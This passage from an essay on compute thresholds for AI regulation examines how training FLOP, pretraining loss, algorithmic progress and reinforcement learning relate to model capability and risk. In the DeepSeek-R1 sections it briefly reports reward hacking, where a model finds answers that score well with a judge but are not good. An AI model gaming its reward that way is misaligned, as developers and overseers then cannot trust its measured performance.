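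Lower loss and greater ability plainly went together here. Anthropic's figures show the same for an unreleased model from November 2026, which had a much lower loss than its predecessors and, 机器之心 reported, a clearly higher capability score than the company's best released model. But the capability labels on OpenAI's scale were added afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the risks of AI, remarks in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post on the proposal, that nobody had predicted where on the scale each capability would fall. OpenAI's forecast for the next stretch also gives a range of loss without naming the abilities. The post adds that different companies' losses are hard to compare because their models differ in tokens, data and training. For example, a model that cuts text into longer pieces has more to predict at each step, so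 it tends to have a higher loss per token.

### From capability to danger

Capability has no unit of measurement, unlike the energy of a nuclear explosion, which can be doubled in a definite sense. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 and then to 88 percent. Those steps are equal on a common statistical scale, but the person did not necessarily gain the same amount of mathematical ability each time. An index can rank models, but a ten-point gap near the bottom may not mean the same as one near the top, and neither converts into an amount of harm.

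Harm also takes several forms. People might use a model to break into computer systems, to get help with a biological weapon or to deceive others on a large scale, and a model that acts on its own might do damage that no user intended. These harms depend on different but related abilities. Epoch AI compared scores on many benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests from the same field and 0.68 between tests from different fields. With a correlation of 0.68, one test accounts for less than half of the variation in the other (0.68² ≈ 0.46). Single benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the overall index, but the lowest was 0.46, even though the index draws on all of them. General capability is therefore a useful but sometimes poor guide to a model's ability in a particular field.

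The same model can also pose very different risks depending on who uses it, how it is released and what tools it has, none of which changes the number of FLOP used to train it. If a company keeps the parameters on its own servers, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If it publishes them, anyone can keep a copy and alter it. A model that can run programs and send messages can do things that one confined to answering questions can't.

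The outcome also depends on defences. An attacker can use a model to find a flaw in software, but the software's owner can use the same model to find and repair it. Which of them benefits depends on who looks first and how quickly users install the repair. In biology, a person with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can check their customers. As defences improve, a capability that was alarming at first may become much less so, even if the model doesn't change.

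Access matters for plutonium as well, since eight kilograms are less of a threat in a guarded store than in a thief's hands. But the guards know what they are guarding against, whereas a government cannot tell from a FLOP count whether to prepare for a cyberattack or an outbreak of disease.

Even if compute predicts loss precisely, it will predict harm poorly if capability and harm are only weakly correlated. As a hypothetical example, the correlations might be 0.95 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.6 between capability and harm. If each quantity depends only on the previous one and on unrelated factors, the correlation between compute and harm is the product of the three, about 0.46, so compute would account for only about a fifth of the variation in harm.

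### Where the relation is strong

Nobody has measured that full chain, but there are good estimates for the part from compute to test scores. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute, calculated as 6ND, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for release date and developer, they found that ten times the compute raised the odds of a correct answer about 2.2-fold, so a model scoring 50 percent would rise to about 69 percent.

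Differences in compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models and 45 percent among those from ten major developers. At the frontier, they explained 80 to 90 percent. That figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best model from the earliest period and the best from the latest, between which compute had grown almost 5,000-fold. Compute was bound to explain most of the difference over so wide a range. Models just above and just below a legal threshold differ much less in compute, so other factors can have more influence on which is more capable.

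Those other factors can have large effects. Even after allowing for developer and release date, the most efficient tenth of the major developers' models were at least 41 times as compute-efficient as the least efficient tenth. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the ratio was 186. A factor of 41 is more than one and a half orders of magnitude, while lawmakers specify training compute to the nearest order of magnitude.

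The data of Mertens and colleagues also end before most of the models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which 6ND does not capture. Leaving it out mattered less when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that trend, but it excluded many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimate.

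Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. The method behind its index, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), makes no assumption about how capability grows with compute or over time. But newer models also tend to use more compute, so the influence of compute is hard to separate from that of release date.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the link between loss and capability for more recent models. It covers 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measures perplexity, or how well the pretrained version of each model predicted new text, adjusted for differences in tokens. Perplexity and release date together predicted the models' scores on Epoch's index with an R² of 0.90, and the type of text made little difference.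 The fit is close, but the sample is small, and the prediction needed the release date because later models scored higher at the same perplexity. For instance, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149.

Compute predicts capability best when the training method stays the same. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 80 public models and found that model families differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute, but one general law fit them all once those differences were taken into account. Loss is even more predictable. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, points to the 2020 study, where loss fell smoothly across seven orders of magnitude of compute, a wider range than most relations in engineering hold over. He also cites OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which used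 models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute.

But developers are always trying to change the method. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future models and training approaches should aim to raise the exponents in their formula. If both exponents reached 1/2, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 44 percent instead of 30.

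## How quickly is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually state it as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve. With a halving time of eight months, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP after about 27 months, because a factor of ten is about 3.32 halvings and 3.32 × 8 ≈ 27. Models just below a legal threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would then have ten times the effective compute of models just below it at the start.

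The figure of eight months comes from one study of models up to 2023, and newer work disagrees with it in both directions.

### How researchers estimate the rate

One method is to pick an old result and find the later training run that matched it with the least compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to results on the same collection of images and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

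The best-known estimate for language models also comes from a statistical fit. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, amount of training text and perplexity on standard test texts. They then added the calendar to the Chinchilla formula. In their version, a model with N parameters from year Y performs as if it had

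N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and a is the rate at which newer methods get more out of each parameter. Training tokens get the same treatment, with a rate of their own. The fit finds the rates that best explain the recorded losses. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add up to the growth of effective compute.

On this estimate, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take 28 months, with a range of 15 to 48 months across the interval. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula. Pooling the ten best gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

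Some of this uncertainty would remain even with more careful statistics, because developers tended to introduce better methods and larger runs at the same time. This makes it hard to tell from the data which of the two lowered the loss. The estimation method also can't distinguish better training text from better use of the same text, and it covers only pretraining.

If the rate held steady from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which accounts for about six of the ten orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. But Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 literally, because they did not see a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They suspected that some innovations help only large models, while others help small models and become useless later.

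### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so their combined gain over an older type of network was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after the team added other researchers' estimates for improvements it had not tested, such as better data, the total for small models stayed under 100-fold.

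The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Since 2017 most developers have used transformers, which can relate each token in a passage directly to the ones before it. When the team trained both at several sizes, the transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew, so its advantage grew with the size of the run.

A new method can save more compute at larger scales, as an example with invented exponents shows. Suppose an old and a new method do equally well at 10^15 FLOP, and that the reducible loss then falls as C^−0.08 for the old one and C^−0.10 for the new. The old method needs 10 times as much compute to match the new one at 10^19 FLOP, and 100 times as much to match it at 10^23 FLOP. Someone who compared the two methods at the scale of each year's largest runs would record rapid algorithmic progress, even if nobody had invented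 anything since the new method appeared.

In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

- the move from LSTMs to transformers: 352×
- the Chinchilla balance between parameters and text: 3.7×
- everything else the team counted: 2.6×

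Together these come to about 3,360×, compared with the earlier 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a statistical argument by Whitfill that larger runs tended to use better methods. Allowing for this might reduce the 22,000× by a factor of ten, to about 2,200×, which would be fairly close to 3,360×.

The 352 figure is the least certain of these numbers. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the team had to extrapolate its curves over several orders of magnitude of compute, which magnifies small errors in the exponents. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The conclusion that two changes produced most of the gain is more robust, since it held when the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction.

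If the gains depend on scale, no single rate applies to every developer. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with more compute each year, gain about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, they stay two times better, so the same series of models shows no progress. Tom Davidson, who led the work on compute-equivalent gains, thinks this matters less inside AI companies. In Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, he guesses that they measure progress every few months, which leaves little time for growing training runs to inflate the result. Outsiders compare published models over a decade, which leaves much more time for that inflation.

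### Newer estimates

Gundlach's team did no experiments on training data and judged that better data had contributed a factor of three at most. Patel and Han (2026) ran such experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models on combinations of public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Because losses on different training texts are hard to compare, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave the same improvement as 12.0 times the compute, and better model design the same as 3.7 times.

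The two effects were largely independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Patel and Han doubt that the data gain would be as large at the frontier, because a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb poor text along with the good. They also think that measurements of compute savings understate the value of research on model design, much of which made very large runs possible. The benefit of better architecture therefore seems to grow with scale, while the benefit of cleaner data may shrink, so it is risky to apply any of these rates at a scale where nobody measured it.

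Other estimates of algorithmic progress are based on benchmark scores rather than pretraining loss. Those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Post-training may explain part of the difference, since it raises benchmark scores without changing the pretraining loss.

Another estimate, listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is based on what users pay to run open models that reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that price fell by a factor of 3.22 a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75). This is the cost of using a model, which can change independently of the cost of training it. Raw prices fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and the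 score, but they also reflect hardware, companies' pricing decisions and the practice of training small models for longer so that they are cheap to run.

| Estimate | Measure | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 28 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extended to the scale of 2023 | 2.1× | 37 months |
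| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 44 months |
| Inference prices | Cost of use at a fixed science score | 3.2× | 24 months |

The central estimates of the time needed for a tenfold reduction differ by less than a factor of two, which is closer than one might expect given their different methods. The intervals around them are much wider, and the one for the price estimate alone runs from 14 months to more than five years. None of these estimates includes the frontier models of 2026, for which the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

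### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish revealed on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, because he thought people generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. He also wrote that much of the recent improvement in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. He still considers compute an important foundation for AI development. Since June, however, Anthropic has proposed a lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

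Meta released Llama 3.1 405B about 29 months before McCandlish's remark. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of mid-2024. At Gundlach's slower rate, it would be equivalent to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. At either rate, a model under the limit could have more than ten times the effective compute of Meta's model with less than three times the actual compute. This is only a rough illustration, because it extends published pretraining estimates beyond the years they cover and assumes that Anthropic and Meta started from equally good methods.

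McCandlish gave no total for any particular model, and because the claim covers only "most" models, the strongest ones could be exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, reports a follow-up message from McCandlish saying that the figure includes post-training. If so, the limit covers the reinforcement learning that the 6ND formula leaves out, and pretraining alone must have used even less compute.

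Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training compute, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He thinks the models below that threshold probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. He had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but he now suspects it used about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips rather than 50,000. These are guesses based on prices and hardware, and the size of the correction shows how little an experienced outsider can infer about a training run.

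Part of the difficulty is that FLOP totals can count operations in different number formats. Nesov's earlier estimate was in operations on 8-bit numbers. Chips perform these about twice as fast as operations on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform them 4.4 times as fast. McCandlish's figure came without a number format. Two developers who report the same FLOP total may therefore have needed quite different numbers of chips.

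backslashN thought the news was very bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Nesov's answer was that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods that became available in 2026 are three times as efficient. A developer with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, which remains a very large run. The reply is reasonable, but both inputs are his own guesses, and Anthropic could settle the first of them by publishing a number.

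The disclosure also doesn't show how unusual Anthropic is. McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he acknowledges that it can't see their figures. If he is right, ranking models by FLOP count is even less reliable across companies than within one. If not, other developers may be reaching the frontier with equally small runs.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's loss figures, which came out two weeks earlier, are a different kind of evidence. Pachocki wrote that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this concern.

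Cotra and Denain, of the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Under a scaling law, steady exponential growth in compute with unchanged methods would instead have made each year's fall a little smaller than the last.

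Progress was uneven over the period covered by the slow first line. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, released in March 2023, lowered log-perplexity by about 0.08, roughly as much as the line falls over the whole period up to early 2026. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though they were released almost three years apart, and that the new decline starts with GPT-5.3. The factor of seven therefore compares a burst of improvement with a mostly flat period, and it would have been smaller if the earlier period had included faster improvement.

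Loss alone can't show whether better methods or larger runs caused the burst, because both raise effective compute. Suppose a fall in loss corresponds to 12 times the effective compute. The developer may have used 12 times as many FLOP with the old method, 3 times as many with a method 4 times as efficient, or the same number with a method 12 times as efficient. All three produce the same point on the chart, but compute would still predict capability well in the first case and would no longer do so in the last. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's openness but said he would love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on the day of McCandlish's disclosure, also shows loss over time.

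In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. According to gw, it is widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements and then used the chips it had gathered meanwhile for a series of larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for this, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months each.

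gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the long plateau well. It also makes a prediction that outsiders could check. A backlog runs out, so the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare chips, whereas a lasting increase in the pace of research would keep it going. Nine months of data are too few to tell.

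The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts that it is. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer and the figures aren't corrected for the change, the later models would look worse than they are, and some of the plateau would not be real. The change came two years too early to explain a break in 2026.

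Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while two capability indices, one of them Epoch AI's, did not. METR suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from producing many tokens, which a test of next-token prediction would not measure. METR offers this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports. Even without an explanation, the mismatch is a reason not to treat a sevenfold faster fall in loss as a sevenfold faster fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

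### Who benefits from efficiency

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that falling compute requirements help large developers as well as small ones. What they call the access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because doing so costs less each year. The performance effect lets each developer get more from its existing budget.

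Suppose a leader trains with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, using the same methods. When those methods become ten times as efficient, the leader has an effective 10^28 FLOP and the follower 10^26. The follower is closer to the leader's original level, but the leader is still a hundred times ahead. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the follower reaches the leader's original level after about 53 months, by which time the leader's effective compute has also grown a hundredfold.

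Pilz and his co-authors concluded that large compute investors would tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others would acquire them later. The interval gives governments and companies some time to study the capabilities and prepare defences, but those defences can't depend indefinitely on only a few companies having a capability. A compute threshold that rises with the frontier will catch the first model with a new ability but miss later models that need less compute to match it. A fixed threshold will apply to more and more developers as budgets grow, but will still miss those who can reach the same ability below the threshold as the compute needed falls each year.

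If better architectures help a run of 10^27 FLOP more than a run of 10^25, the follower's methods improve more slowly than the leader's, and the follower needs longer than 53 months. At an improvement of 2.1 times a year, the follower would need a little over six years. If Patel and Han's suspicion about data is right, the interval could be shorter, since cleaner text may help small runs most and public collections of such text are open to anyone.

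The argument is simplest when all developers have the same methods, but McCandlish's disclosure is a reason to doubt that they do. Companies keep many of their improvements secret. A developer with much better methods can reach a new capability before a rival with more chips, so the first dangerous model might not come from the largest run. When those methods leak or a rival rediscovers them, the rival gains years of average progress at once.

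## How much capability does reinforcement learning add after pretraining?

Pretraining loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods but not the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Reinforcement learning also added very little compute at first, so for a while developers got large gains in test scores while hardly changing the FLOP count.

### Attempts, scores and adjustments

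The reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models uses tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek did it. The model receives a question without a worked solution and writes several separate attempts at it, including its reasoning. A program compares each final answer with the known one or, for coding tasks, runs the code against a set of tests. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the process repeats with new questions.

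The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt did relative to the others on the same question:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets +3.9, so the method reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that already succeeds sometimes.

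DeepSeek scored answers with fixed rules because using a model as the judge can lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds answers that score well but aren't good. This is a large part of why reinforcement learning has worked best in fields where answers can be checked.

The rules gave no credit for length, but the answers grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often in the middle of solutions.

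### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a useful case because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on human examples. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, well above the average for human competitors. Accuracy reached 86.7 percent when the team used the model's most common answer from many attempts at each question.

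The published settings give a rough upper limit on the run's compute. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If every attempt had run to the maximum length, the model would have written about 211 billion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion, about 74 times as many. Each token takes more compute in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate it (2N operations) before being trained on it (6N). But for a model of the same size pretrained on as much text as Llama 3.1, the run would still have added only about 2 percent to the 6ND figure. This estimate leaves out the extra compute needed to handle very long texts. Most attempts were far shorter than the maximum, so the true share was probably smaller.

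Reinforcement learning raised accuracy fivefold for 2 percent more compute, a remarkable but narrow gain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also improved at competitive programming and graduate-level science questions, but it remained limited at writing and general question answering, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. DeepSeek needed several more rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the released model, DeepSeek-R1. In the last round, it used scores based on human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer led to reward hacking.

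### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026 contains the best evidence that the same thing happens in leading commercial models. It pairs the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. 机器之心 reported these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
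| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Claude losses are not comparable with the OpenAI ones, but within each company, models with the same loss have clearly different scores. Three Claude models with the same loss span more than ten points, and o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o at the same loss. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's own index.

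According to Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), OpenAI scaled up pretraining by about another factor of ten for GPT-4.5. The model had a much lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, but o1 and o3 beat it despite having a considerably higher loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, which is one of Kaplan's reasons for opposing such a limit.

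In a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do "but not an upper bound". A pretrained model with a given loss will probably reach at least a certain level of capability after ordinary post-training. Fissile mass, by contrast, sets a maximum for the fission yield but no minimum. For someone trying to rule out danger, lacking a maximum is a more serious problem than lacking a minimum.

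These comparisons are not controlled experiments, however. Two models with equal loss may not share the same pretrained version, and OpenAI measured its losses only on code, so models that match there could differ on other text. Post-training also includes more than reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 2.9 points over its predecessor before Anthropic had released any reasoning model. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, though this affects comparisons between companies more than comparisons within a company.

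Anthropic's newer models show that loss has not become useless either. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven of them, four released and three internal:

| Model (2026) | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
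| Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The score rises each time the loss falls, except that the August model scored slightly below Opus 5.5. Presumably all seven models had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so pretraining again accounts for much of the difference between them. The gain for a given drop in loss still varies a lot. The score rose 4.7 points for a drop of 0.002 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but only 2 points for a drop of 0.006 between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

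### How much of the gain is longer thinking?

Reasoning models also use more computation per answer. Because o1 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers and GPT-4o mostly doesn't, the 15.5-point gap between them reflects both extra training and this extra computation.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of the training itself from the effect of longer answers. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was probably derived from 3.6, and plotted their scores on AIME math problems against the number of tokens in their answers. At equal length, 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model, did only a little better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens, which made each answer cost about 30 times as much.

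The DeepSeek run suggests the same thing. After 8,200 steps, the team doubled the maximum answer length, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Taking the most common of many answers to each question then added almost nine points to accuracy with no further training.

But it would be wrong to subtract the effect of length and credit reinforcement learning with only the remainder, because a model without this training may gain very little from more tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 20 with short answers and 22 with long ones, and that after reinforcement learning it scores 25 and 60. The training then adds 5 points at short length and 38 at long length, and neither figure is more correct. The larger figure is the better guide to what a released model can do, because the ability to use long reasoning is now in the parameters and any user can pay for the tokens.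 Kaplan's pairs call for more caution when the question is what the training FLOP achieved by themselves.

A single score per model is also becoming harder to define. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how much it reasons.

### Ord's exchange rate

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's AIME accuracy, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference-time compute (compute at the time of use). The horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a factor of 100. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference-time compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with more reinforcement learning. Ord points out that the line for reinforcement learning is almost exactly half as steep. Reinforcement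 learning compute would therefore have to grow about 10,000-fold to match the effect of a 100-fold rise in inference-time compute.

A later OpenAI chart, from the launch of o3, covers the full 10,000-fold range. Accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26 to 88 percent, or about 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord also checked the rate by comparing token use. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, so it should match o1 with about a third of the tokens, and on OpenAI's charts it does. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on a software test and on GPQA Diamond science questions. This would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not confirmed one.

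Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning provides little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token of text, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

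From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model took about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Earlier studies suggest that matching one of those steps would take about 1,000 times the inference-time compute, which Ord converts to about a million times the reinforcement learning compute. He calls this an educated guess, and it does look shaky, since one of the studies it relies on is about board games.

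The exchange rate is better supported, but the evidence comes from one company's charts and mainly from one mathematics test. Comparisons between released models, such as o3 and GPT-5, also mix the effect of reinforcement learning with changes in the pretrained model, the rest of post-training and the test settings. A clean measurement would require giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and testing them all with the same token budget. OpenAI's training curves for o1 come close to this.

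The rate may also depend on the pretrained model. *Ring-Zero* (Zhou, 2026), which describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero-style training with a trillion-parameter model, reports that larger models learned from fewer samples and reached higher maximum scores. If that holds generally, better pretraining makes each FLOP of reinforcement learning add more capability, and the rate Ord measured on models from 2024 and 2025 could be too pessimistic for later ones.

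The coding company Cognition offers a cleaner comparison than most because its before and after models share the same pretrained base. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company further trained Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. The model's score rose from 44.2 to 50.0 percent on the coding test FrontierCode and from 68.5 to 73.0 percent on another, DeepSWE. Cognition reports that scores improved across the whole range of costs, so longer answers were not the only cause. These are the developer's own figures for its own specialty. They show that this kind of training could still improve a model in September 2026, but also that it had limits. On Terminal-Bench 4, the hardest test in the comparison, the new model scored 27.3 percent, up from 21.5, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored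 55.8.

In November 2025 Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce another jump or two in reasoning ability before it became too expensive to scale further. He worried that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Progress since then counts against that worry. Pretraining loss at both OpenAI and Anthropic has fallen quickly since early 2026, and the best released Claude model is now about 39 AECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He may still be right about cost, which would help explain why companies have put so much effort back into pretraining.

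### Breaks in the trend

If reinforcement learning adds so much, its effect should be visible in the overall pace of progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when the first reasoning models arrived. Better pretraining is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at that point, and the sharp fall that Cotra and Denain found began only in February 2026. Based on the same loss record, thezvi credits almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

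The timing differs between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist breaks the index down by developer and finds that only OpenAI's pace changed in 2024. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Many people credit this later change to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic. If the two changes had separate causes, one might expect the industry's leading edge to have doubled its pace twice, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

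This is a good argument, but it rests on data that nostalgebraist concedes are sparse and noisy. It also needs to account for why Anthropic saw no break for months after releasing its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Perhaps the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than its introduction. Anthropic's pretraining loss also began to fall steeply in 2026, so reinforcement learning cannot explain everything that followed.

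### Adding it to the count

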